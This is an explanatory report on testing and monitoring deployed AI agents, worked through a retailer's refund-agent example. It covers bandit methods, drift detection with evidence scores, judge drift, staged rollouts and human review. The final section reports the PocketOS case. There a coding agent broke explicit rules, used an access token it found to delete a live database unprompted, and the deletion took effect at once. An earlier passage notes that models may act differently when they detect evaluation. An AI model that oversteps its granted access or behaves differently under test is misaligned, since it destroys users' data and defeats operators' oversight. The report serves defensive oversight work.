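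These methods approve a policy before anyone uses it, whereas conservative bandit algorithms learn during use. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns only the result of the one it chose. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) requires that at every moment the program's total reward so far is at least a share 1 − *α* of what the default option would have earned. The program keeps a budget, the amount by which it is ahead of that minimum, and tries a new option only if the budget would stay positive even under a pessimistic estimate of how well the option works.

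If each correct refund at the refund desk earns 1, the team is the default and earns an average of 0.96 per request, and *α* is 1%, then the minimum is 0.9504 per request. Each request the team handles therefore adds an average of 0.0096 to the budget.

| Lower limit for the agent's share of correct refunds | Effect of one agent request on the budget | Team requests needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
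| 0%, because it is untested | −0.9504 | 99 |
| 90% | −0.0504 | about 5 |
| 95.04% | 0 | none |

The agent starts with about 1% of requests and gets more as the evidence improves. Wu and colleagues prove that this sacrifices less learning than building up a large budget first and experimenting afterwards. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to choices that depend on the individual case, and *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) to tasks with many steps, where returning to the baseline may not restore the budget at once. For example, an employee who takes over halfway through a refund can't undo a false promise the agent has already made.

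All these methods require accurate measurement of the reward. If the agent gets 90% of refunds right but its record shows 95.5%, the budget appears to grow with every request, even though every 1,000 requests the agent handles produce about 50 fewer correct refunds than the promised minimum.

### InvEvolve: certified policies written by a language model

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, apply this approach to programs written by a language model. The programs decide how much stock a shop should order, and their cost includes both storage and lost sales. In each period, the system works in four steps:

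1. A manager names a reference policy, one of several standard ordering rules.
2. The language model writes a new ordering rule as a short program.
3. The system replays past demand and calculates how much the new rule would have saved compared with the reference.
4. A rule counts as safe only if its average saving, minus an allowance for chance, is at least *ξ*, an allowance for differences between past and future demand. To become the new front-runner, it must also beat the current one by a set amount.

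Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the model sees the earlier results. If no rule passes, the shop uses the reference policy.

The safety guarantee assumes that the allowance for chance covers all the comparisons at once and that *ξ* is at least as large as the true gap between replay and real use. The guarantee of improvement also assumes that the model has some chance of writing a good rule in each round. If that chance is *q* and there are *J* rounds, the system finds a certified improvement with probability at least 1 − *δ* − (1 − *q*)^*J*. With *q* and *δ* both at 5% and 60 rounds, this is about 90%.

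InvEvolve had a lower cost than the best of five standard rules in 25 of 30 synthetic cases and 20 of 30 cases based on real retail sales. In those cases, it cut costs by an average of 15.9% and 9.2%, respectively. These are good results for the search, but they don't test the guarantee. Testing it would require counting how often a certified rule did worse than its reference.

The formal allowance for chance is also too large for short records. If *B* is the largest possible daily saving or loss, *N* the number of comparisons and *m* the number of replayed days, the allowance is

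*B* × √(2 ln(2*N*/*δ*) / *m*).

With 60 rounds, up to 125 comparisons and a *δ* of 5%, the allowance is 41% of *B* for 100 days and 22% for a year, so few realistic savings would pass. For short records, Huang and colleagues used a smaller allowance in their experiments, based on weekly averages, which they describe as a heuristic that does not establish the formal guarantee. They also had to estimate *ξ* from gaps in earlier periods, since nobody can observe future demand when choosing a rule.

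The retail data had a gap that resembles the underpaid refund. A till records only sales, so it misses demand the shop couldn't meet. If ten customers want a product and the shelf holds six, the till records six sales and nothing about the other four customers. Replaying those records would make a rule that stocks six a day look perfect. The researchers flagged days with suspiciously low sales and estimated the missing demand, but they don't claim to have recovered it exactly. The certificate for these cases therefore depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

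Replay works better for inventory than for refunds. Customers mostly want the same goods whichever ordering rule the shop uses. In a refund conversation, though, the customer's second message depends on how the agent answered the first, so a recording can't show what the customer would have written to a different agent.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

Every guarantee described so far depends on future tasks resembling the tested ones. The agent in the earlier comparison failed on 3% of simple requests and 9% of complex ones. In a test with 80% simple requests, its overall failure rate would be 4.2%, which is under the 5% limit. If the share of simple requests later fell to 60%, the rate would rise to 5.4%.

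The bound of 3/*n* also requires independent runs. If the 300 test runs repeat 30 orders ten times each, and each order gives the same result every time, the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Runs can also be dependent because they share conditions. If they all take place on a day when the order database works well, they provide little evidence about days when it doesn't.

The outcome measure has to cover everything the baseline's does. A test that checks only payment amounts would pass an agent that pays the right amounts but skips required approvals, and a larger sample would only make the retailer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

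Finally, the agent has to behave the same way in tests as in real use, because tests cannot bound failures that occur only in real use.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

One way to keep track of such assumptions is assume-guarantee reasoning, which attaches them to the parts of a system. Each part has a contract under which it delivers its guarantee if its assumption holds, here with a stated probability. One part's guarantee then serves as the next part's assumption. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers with such contracts for AI agents. Its example is a care-home robot, and the last column adapts it to refunds.

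| Layer | Guarantee for the robot | Counterpart at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| User | The plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the rules | The planned refund fits the policy and has any required approval |
| Operational | The robot acts only in conditions for which it has been certified | The order and payment records are available and up to date |
| Functional | The robot causes no collision and uses no excessive force | Each payment matches the approved amount |

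Suppose three layers deliver their guarantees with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Their failure rates are 5%, 10% and 8%, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 23%, and the whole system is safe with probability at least 0.77, whether or not the failures are related. We can get a more precise figure if we know how likely each later layer is to succeed when the earlier ones have. If those probabilities were, for illustration, 0.94 for the second layer and 0.96 for the third, we would multiply 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 to get about 0.857.

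These two formulas are correct, but another of the paper's bounds is not. The paper adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together to the 0.77, and presents the sum as a guaranteed minimum. In general, the sum is a maximum, because it overcounts runs in which all three layers fail. In the paper's example, this "minimum" is 0.830, while the exact probability from the same inputs is 0.826. A retailer that used the formula could promise more safety than it has.

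The claim that three layers are "structurally required" is also weaker than it sounds, because the argument for it supports only checking at three points in time. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the information for the three checks becomes available at different times, which is convincing for a robot. But they count a single program that makes all three checks in sequence as a three-layer system with hidden boundaries. Using separate components is a further choice that makes the checks easier to audit. For a refund agent, which has no continuous movement to control, the third layer could be a one-line check before each payment.

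The paper reports no experiments, and Bensalem and colleagues describe the bounds as a "certification target rather than deployable certificates". They acknowledge that runs of a language model are not independent, that one underlying model can make several layers fail together, and that the probabilities must be measured again whenever the model changes. The approach is also demanding. If the layers' failure rates are added up, a guarantee that 95% of refunds are correct allows the three layers to fail on only 5% of requests in total, or about 1.7% each. Confirming a rate that low for one layer takes at least 180 independent runs without a failure, and at least 360 if the monitor catches only half of that layer's failures.

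## Detecting decline after release

Suppose the refund agent passes its test and goes live with a failure rate of 4%, as good as the human team's. The guarantee covers only the agent, the tools and the mix of requests in that test. Drift is a change over time in the tasks, the agent or the instrument that measures them, and any such change can make the guarantee false.

| What changes | Example at the refund desk | Who causes it |
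|---|---|---|
| Tasks | After the holidays, more requests involve several returned items | Customers |
| Instructions | An engineer shortens the agent's instructions | The refund desk's own team |
| Model | A new model answers under the old name | The model's provider |
| Tools | The order service starts to return only the first ten items of an order | Another department |
| Measuring instrument | The LLM judge becomes stricter | The judge's provider |

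Of the five changes, only the shortened instructions would go through the refund desk's own release process. A retailer that tests the agent only before each release will miss the other four, so it has to keep testing between releases.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives a similar list and argues that a detected change may require suspending old guarantees and rebuilding them. For the retailer, this means that 300 clean runs from before the change no longer support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and the count of clean runs restarts at zero.

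A rise in failures doesn't always mean the agent has become worse than the employees, because they would also make more mistakes if the requests got harder. To check, the retailer can keep sending a few percent of requests, chosen at random, to employees and compare their failure rate with the agent's.

### Repeated significance tests

An ordinary significance test calculates how likely a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be if nothing had changed, and raises an alarm if that probability is below 5%. The risk of a false alarm grows with each test, as it does with a monitor that checks a run after every step. Testing each week's refunds once gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

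The retailer could instead test after every run, using all the data so far. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly per test, but it keeps growing. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that with most common tests, anyone who keeps testing long enough is certain to get a false alarm. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

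Netflix engineers saw developers repeatedly check results as data arrived during canary releases, which go to a small group of users first. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while a test designed for continuous use raised none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated surveys with no real effect when results were checked after every ten respondents.

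Testing only once, on a date fixed in advance, avoids the false alarms but lets a serious decline continue until that date. The retailer could also plan a fixed number of tests and make each one stricter. With 52 tests a year, a significance level of about 0.1% for each keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%.

### A test for continuous use

The evidence score that E-valuator calculates for the steps of a single run also works across runs. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 8%, the retailer starts the score at 1 and updates it whenever it learns the outcome of a run:

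- after a failure, it multiplies the score by 0.08/0.04 = 2;
- after a success, it multiplies the score by 0.92/0.96 ≈ 0.958;
- if the score reaches 20, it raises an alarm.

While the failure rate stays at 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 = 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the retailer checks it.

A healthy agent has about 24 successes for each failure. They reduce the score to 36% of its value and the failure doubles it, so over 25 runs the score falls by 28%. At a failure rate of 8%, only 11.5 successes come with each failure on average, and the score grows by about 23% every 12.5 runs. It takes nearly 15 such cycles to get from 1 to 20. In logarithms, the average growth per run is

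0.08 × ln 2 + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.96) ≈ 0.0163,

and ln 20 / 0.0163 ≈ 184 runs. The true average is nearer 200, because the last failure usually carries the score past 20. The wait also varies widely, and about one in ten lasts more than 400 runs.

This calculation assumes that the score is at 1 when the decline begins. After 1,000 healthy runs, the score is typically around two millionths, and if the agent then gets worse, the score would need about 990 runs to reach 20. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* handles an unknown starting point by averaging the scores for all possible starts. The retailer could start a new score every morning and use the average of the year's 365 scores, counting those that haven't started yet as 1. The chance of a false alarm over the year is still at most 5%. Detection is slower than when a single score starts at 1 as the decline begins, because one day's score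 may have to reach 7,300 to lift the average to 20 by itself. This takes about 550 runs, counted from the morning after the decline begins.

At Netflix, Lindon and colleagues used a test that compares whole distributions, not just averages. It took about 65 seconds to detect a release that made videos start more slowly, and 11 seconds to detect another that stopped some videos from playing. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. These are two chosen examples from a service with enormous traffic, so they show what is possible more than what is typical. They also added a rule that ends the test once it has shown that any difference between the versions is too small to matter. Without such a rule, the lack of an alarm could mean either that the new version is fine or that there is still too little data to tell.

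The refund test also assumes that runs fail independently. *Let Them Peek* (2026) notes that the measurements companies use in such experiments are strongly correlated from day to day. If the order database returns bad data for ten minutes and five refunds in a row fail, the score rises 32-fold, so a short outage can set off an alarm meant for lasting decline. The retailer can reduce this risk by counting failures with the same cause as a single failure.

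### Small changes and late outcomes

Smaller declines take much longer to detect. The figures below compare a desk where automatic checks cover every run (about 1,430 a day) with one where reviewers check 30 random runs a day. They use multipliers designed for each rise.

| Failure rate rises from 4% to | Average runs to an alarm | If every run is checked | If reviewers check 30 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
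| 12% | 54 | 1 hour | 2 days |
| 8% | 184 | 3 hours | 6 days |
| 6% | 660 | 11 hours | 22 days |
| 5% | 2,480 | 1.7 days | 12 weeks |

A test designed for one size of decline can be poor at detecting another. If the rate rises only to 6%, the test designed for 8% needs about 1,900 runs instead of 660. At 5%, its score shrinks on average, so it may never raise an alarm. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives a similar example with a test designed to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. For a 60% coin, the test took 139 tosses on average. For a 55% coin, it took 235 tosses and detected the bias only about half the time. The retailer can average several scores designed for different rises, but the alarm for each rise will then come slightly later.

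Waiting to learn outcomes adds to the delay in detecting a decline. If the retailer learns of wrong refunds only from complaints that arrive three weeks later, an alarm that needs three hours of data comes three weeks and three hours after the decline began. By then the agent has handled about 30,000 more requests. At a failure rate of 8%, it has made about 1,200 more failures than it would have at 4%.

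Late complaints also make recent refunds look better than old ones, because last week's refunds have had less time to produce complaints than last month's. The retailer should therefore compare refunds at the same age, such as 21 days after payment.

Missed failures slow detection too. If the monitor catches half of all failures, the recorded rate rises from 2% to 4%, and the average wait roughly doubles to 380 runs. If the monitor catches none of the new failures, the recorded rate doesn't rise and there is no alarm.

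### Telling a worse agent from a changed judge

Suppose an LLM judge reads the agent's replies, and the share it marks as wrong doubles. The agent may have got worse, or the judge's provider may have switched to a stricter version. If the retailer guesses wrong, it will either withdraw an agent that still works or keep one that has got worse.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already scored. While the main monitor tracks the judge's scores for new output, the current judge regularly rescores a random anchor. A second evidence score tracks the gap between the judge's scores for the anchors and the human ones. Because the anchors and their human scores never change, a lasting change in this gap must come from the judge.

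The two alarms can go off at different times, so Li uses a guard window of *W* items to decide between the explanations:

1. If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is "no change".
2. If the anchor alarm goes off alone, before the main alarm, or at most *W* items after it, the verdict is "the judge changed".
3. If the main alarm goes off and no anchor alarm comes before it or within *W* items after it, the verdict is "the product got worse".

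Li tested this on 1,498 answers from AI assistants and 1,498 summaries, all rated by humans. Each test stream had 1,200 items, and any change began at item 300. The main setup used 200 anchors and scored one after every fifth item.

The tests included two real changes to the judge. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored almost every criterion slightly higher, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, the model stayed the same, but a stricter prompt told it to choose the lower of two plausible scores. This lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23.

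| Judge change | Material | Guard window | Verdict "judge" | Verdict "product" | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Answers | 50 | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0 |
| New version | Summaries | 50 | 50 of 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Stricter prompt | Answers | 50 | 91 of 120 | 29 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt | Answers | 300 | 110 of 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt | Summaries | 300 | 120 of 120 | 0 | 0 |

The alarms in all 60 streams show that the anchors can reveal a small, unannounced change, although the median delay was 498 items. They are weaker evidence that the method identifies the cause correctly. The new version raised scores, and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so it was unlikely to attribute the change to the product. Li's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 97% on the same data, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The 60 streams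 also draw on the same items and the same version change, so they don't show how often the method would detect other updates.

The stricter prompt is the harder test because it lowers scores just as a worse product would. A wider guard window gave the anchors more time and reduced the wrong verdicts from 29 to 10. In half of the 120 runs the product had also got worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. The method therefore failed to report a real decline in 53 of the 110 cases counted as correct. After dealing with a change of judge, the retailer has to check the agent again.

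Using too few anchors can cause a false alarm about the product, which can be worse than a slow alarm. In one test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and left the product unchanged. With 50 anchors, one scored after every twentieth item, the main monitor reacted first and wrongly signalled a decline in the product in 48 of 60 runs.

Li also tried an ordinary significance test on the anchors, repeating it after every new score. When nothing had changed, the test raised false alarms on 75% of the answer streams and 67% of the summary streams. The evidence score raised false alarms on 3% of each.

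The cost depends on how often the system uses an expensive judge. In Li's main setup, a cheap judge scored every item and the expensive one scored 30% of them, plus the anchors. This cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. The runs with 110 correct verdicts cost slightly more, at 68% to 71%. A setup that cost 21% as much missed most real declines in the product. At Li's prices, having the expensive judge score all 10,000 refunds would cost only about $16 a week, although long traces would cost more. None of these figures includes paying people to score the anchors.

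The anchors can also become outdated. If the retailer extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, a human verdict based on the old rule becomes wrong, and a judge that correctly applies the new rule will appear to have drifted. The retailer has to relabel the anchors whenever the policy changes.

### Declines hidden in an average

In another of Li's experiments, only the helpfulness of the product's creative-writing answers declined. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the milder form of this decline, whether the expensive judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. A monitor that kept a separate score for each topic and criterion detected it in almost none of the runs at 10%, half at 20% and about 72% at 30%.

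Averaging can hide a decline at the refund desk in the same way. Suppose customs refunds make up 5% of requests, and their failure rate jumps from 4% to 24%. The overall rate rises only to 5%, and detecting that rise takes about 2,480 runs. If the retailer keeps separate scores for 20 kinds of refund, each score needs a threshold of 400 instead of 20 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. Even so, the customs score would reach its threshold after roughly 25 customs refunds, or about 500 requests of all kinds.

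This works only if someone has chosen the right categories. A decline that affects customers who write in Portuguese would be spread across all 20 kinds of refund.

### The moving baseline

Suppose the retailer compares each new version of the agent with the previous one and accepts it if its failure rate is at most one percentage point higher. Five releases can then raise the failure rate from 4% to 9%, and weekly mistakes from 400 to 900, even though each one passes the check.

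Losing the full five points is unlikely if each check provides a strict statistical guarantee, because a version that is exactly one point worse has only a 5% chance of passing. But with 20,000 checked runs, a version that is half a point worse passes about 95% of the time, and five such releases would add 250 mistakes a week. Collecting more data makes these smaller losses more likely to pass, because the test becomes better at confirming that each one is within the one-point limit.

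Medical researchers know the same problem from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the current one. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard of comparison for the next trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns of the same risk for stents and heart valves when companies test each generation of a device only against the one before.

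The risk grows when patients switch between the treatments in a trial, because switching makes the two groups more alike. If 10% of them switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A new version of a refund agent can likewise look better than it is if it passes difficult requests back to the old version and the retailer credits the new version with the results.

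### Comparing with a fixed reference

The remedy in medicine is to tie the permitted loss to a fixed reference. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the original trials that compared the standard drug with a placebo. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* summarizes the approach of US and European regulators, who typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the standard drug's advantage over a placebo. They also limit the loss to what is clinically acceptable, and the stricter of the two limits applies. The official US guidance is the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016).

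At the refund desk, the human team can take the place of the placebo. If the team fails on 4% of requests and the first approved agent fails on 3%, the agent's advantage is one percentage point. If every later version must keep at least half of that advantage, none may fail on more than 3.5% of requests.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared several rules for approving updates to diagnostic programs in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients a program identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures switched places with each update. In another, the updates improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better.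 The figures show the average sensitivity of the program in use at the end of the simulation.

| Each update has to match | Slowly worsening updates | Updates that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| (No updates allowed) | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| All earlier approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each update only with the last version allowed a steady decline in the first simulation. Comparing it only with the first version prevented that decline but lost much of the progress in the second simulation, because an update could be much worse than the current program and still match the weak original. Comparing it with every earlier approved version avoided both problems.

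That rule fails when conditions change so much that the ranking of the versions keeps reversing. In a simulation of such conditions, the rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while keeping the first version would have given 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that earlier methods control the risk of bad approvals only if the data distribution stays the same. Monitors face a related trade-off. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports that, in simulated groups of agents, a fixed baseline flags healthy learning as a fault, while a baseline that follows recent behavior can miss a slow decline.

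A fixed reference can also go out of date. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* notes that a drug's advantage over a placebo may have shrunk since anyone last measured it. Likewise, the human team's 4% error rate comes from one autumn's requests, and employees might get 6% of today's requests wrong.

The retailer can deal with this by keeping the reference system fixed and measuring it again on current requests. It can run the first approved agent in shadow mode and keep sending a few requests to employees. It makes sense to keep more than one reference because the retailer can't rerun the first agent if the provider withdraws the original model, and employees who handle only a few refunds a week may lose their skill.

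## When to withhold deployment until failures are visible

Even a good test for decline takes days or weeks to raise an alarm, and the agent keeps paying refunds in the meantime. The retailer has to decide how much to let the agent do before anyone can reliably see its mistakes. The argument for holding it back has three premises:

1. A company should keep running an agent only if people would notice a serious failure in time to stop it.
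2. Nobody knows whether they would notice in time without measuring the detection rate and the time to detection.
3. Limited use, such as a trial on a few percent of requests, gives most of the protection of waiting.

If all three premises are true, a retailer that has not measured its monitor should withhold full deployment, although it can start with limited use. Each premise needs some qualification.

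### Which failures people have to notice

The first premise is too strong for agents that can do little harm. If an agent that suggests search keywords for a shop's products got some keywords wrong for a year, the shop would lose almost nothing.

Failures in the human process may also be no easier to see than the agent's. The retailer learned that its employees get 4% of refunds wrong only by having reviewers check a sample. A rule that stopped every process with unseen failures would have stopped employees from handling refunds before the agent was deployed.

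People's mistakes often vary more than an agent's. If one of twenty employees misreads a new return rule, the other nineteen still apply it correctly, and one of them may notice the mistake. An agent that misreads the rule can repeat the mistake on every request the rule covers. But a wrong training manual can mislead a whole team in the same way, so it is fairer to hold people and agents to the same standard and ask how much money each could lose before anyone noticed.

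Noticing a failure doesn't stop it, either. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly. The refund desk needs a switch that sends new requests back to the employees, and someone on every shift with the authority to use it.

### Expected loss before detection

The first premise works better as a limit on losses:

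expected loss before detection = volume × failure rate × cost per failure × time to detection.

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 weekly requests (0.1%) end in a serious failure that costs $200, such as a refund for goods the customer never sent back.

| Time to detection | Failures | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 | about $290 |
| 1 week | 10 | $2,000 |
| 6 weeks | 60 | $12,000 |

A retailer willing to lose $1,000 has to detect the problem within half a week. If the agent handles only 5% of requests, the retailer has ten weeks.

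Time to detection depends on the detection rate. Suppose the monitor catches each failure with probability *s*, independently of the others. On average, 1/*s* failures then occur up to and including the first one it catches. If each costs *c*, and the agent runs for a further time *D* before somebody stops it, the expected loss is

*c*/*s* + (volume × failure rate × *c* × *D*).

| Detection rate | Average failures up to the first alarm | Loss if the agent stops a day later |
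|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1.3 | about $550 |
| 10% | 10 | about $2,300 |
| 1% | 100 | about $20,300 |

The volume of requests doesn't affect the first term, because a busier desk gets its first alarm sooner but after the same number of failures. In practice the loss would be higher, because staff who receive many false alarms won't stop the agent at the first alarm. If the monitor can't detect a certain kind of failure, *s* is zero and the loss has no limit.

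The retailer doesn't know the failure rate before release either, but it can use the upper bound from its tests. That bound was 1.7%, after 300 runs in which a monitor known to catch at least 59% of failures flagged none. If the agent failed at that rate and every failure were serious, the failures would cost $34,000 a week, or $204,000 over six weeks.

Waiting can also be a mistake on these figures. Suppose the agent saves $3,000 a week before serious failures are counted, and the retailer needs six weeks to build and test a monitor. Waiting would then cost $18,000 in lost savings. If the lower failure rate is the true one, failures over those six weeks would cost $12,000, so running the agent unmonitored would leave the retailer $6,000 ahead. At the higher rate, the retailer would have a net loss of $186,000. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the higher rate has more than about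 a 3% chance of being the true one. A retailer that hasn't measured its detection rate would struggle to show that the chance is lower than that.

### Failures that appear only in real use

The second premise seems impossible to satisfy, because some failures never appear in tests. According to Rao and colleagues, this is because a model can respond differently to the same input, a test environment can't reproduce everything that users do, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may then behave differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that an agent's behavior depends on the user and the product as well as the model, so tests before release can't fully describe it. A retailer could therefore never release an agent if it first had to know its detection rate for every real failure.

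Tests with planted faults show how often the monitor catches the costliest failures that anyone has thought of, and how long after a wrong payment an employee's phone rings. Failures that nobody has thought of can only be found in real use, which is a reason to start with a small deployment.

Cost is a harder objection. The workshop participants named the expense of monitoring as a barrier, especially for long agent tasks. Rao and colleagues describe how human review falls behind when a company adds users quickly. Reviewing 600 random refunds a week at five minutes each takes 50 hours. At $30 an hour, that costs $1,500, half of what the agent saves. The retailer can review fewer refunds once the agent has a good record. But if the agent is profitable only without review, the retailer doesn't know that it is profitable.

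Monitoring also costs some privacy, because reviewers read customers' letters, though storing the letters apart from the payment records limits who sees them.

### Limited use in stages

The third premise depends on what the agent is allowed to do in the meantime. Each of these stages adds one kind of access.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the stage can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
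| Shadow mode | Processes real requests without any effect | Wrong amounts and missing approvals on the current mix of requests | How customers would answer the agent's questions |
| Read-only access | Looks up orders and answers customers, but cannot pay | Misleading replies, and tools that return incomplete data | Wrong or repeated payments |
| Human approval | Proposes payments, which an employee approves or rejects | Mistakes that employees recognize, and how the payment service responds | Mistakes that employees also miss |
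| Canary release | Pays a small random share of refunds by itself | Complaints, reversed payments and other real outcomes | Rare failures, and problems that arise only at full volume |

Every stage carries some risk. In shadow mode the agent already reads customers' data, and with read-only access it can still promise a customer a refund they won't receive.

A canary release limits losses. If the agent handles 2% of requests for four weeks, it processes 800 refunds. At a serious-failure rate of 0.1%, the expected loss is $160, compared with $8,000 for a full release over the same time. The third premise is therefore right about protection. But the small release also gives up 98% of the agent's savings, so the retailer gets evidence about the agent at nearly the cost of waiting.

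A canary release without alarms is also weak evidence about rare failures. With 800 refunds, there is a 45% chance that a failure of this kind never occurs. If the monitor catches 76% of such failures, the chance of an alarm is only 46%. The retailer should therefore plant faults during the trial to check that the monitor works.

Each stage also has to last long enough for its slowest outcomes to appear. If complaints take three weeks to arrive, a two-week canary release can't show them. As with monitors, the retailer should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before it sees any results.

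### How people supervise agents

Human approval protects customers only while employees read what they approve. The Anthropic study, published in February 2026, shows how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. It uses data from Claude Code, a single product used mostly for programming, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. These calls cover many kinds of work, but the researchers couldn't group them into sessions.

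By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action before it runs, but they can turn this requirement off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

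The interruptions are weak evidence that users catch failures. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in another 17% of cases they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The study doesn't show how many failures users missed. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, and Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop differently where outputs are harder to check.

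In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Long tasks are also hard to watch. Most turns in Claude Code last less than a minute, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

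Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. A high approval rate doesn't show whether people are reviewing carefully. If the refund agent proposes the right refund 96% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 96% of its proposals, but so might a reviewer who rejects 4% at random. To distinguish between them, the retailer can mix deliberately wrong proposals in with the real ones and count how many the employees reject.

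Approval also covers only one moment in a run. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that agents require more than a human in the loop, and describe auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering the agent as it works. Many companies limit the agent instead. In the survey of production teams, most agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share may be higher for agents outside software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the calls and where much of the work is easy to undo. Even at 0.8%, a run of 20 calls would have a 15% chance of including at least one irreversible call if such calls were spread evenly. In the earlier trace, one of the refund run's two tool calls pays out money.

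### The PocketOS deletion

The expected-loss formula assumes a loss grows over time, so faster detection makes it smaller. But an irreversible action can cause the whole loss at once.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. It took about nine seconds by the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane, which Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* for ABC News. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's account and that of Railway, the company that hosted the database, agree on the main steps:

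1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match.
2. It found an access token for Railway on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account.
3. It used the token to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. Railway's programming interface carried out the command at once, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database.

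The backups seemed to have gone as well. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane said they were stored in the same volume and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and it restored the data about 30 minutes after its chief executive and Crane got in touch. According to Farrant (2026) in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, PocketOS had by then had an outage of more than 30 hours.

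A monitor that checked the system once a minute would have had a 15% chance of checking during those nine seconds, and someone would then have had to react in the seconds that remained. Faster detection could have shortened the outage but could hardly have prevented the deletion. Similarly, an alarm one minute after the refund agent makes its rare $50,000 mistake can prevent a second mistake but doesn't recover the money.

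Protection against a destructive action has to come before the action or make it reversible. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and it broke them. A narrower token would have been more reliable, because the agent could not have used it to delete the live database. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Some people blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied that the agent had found the token by itself, but an agent can use any token it finds.

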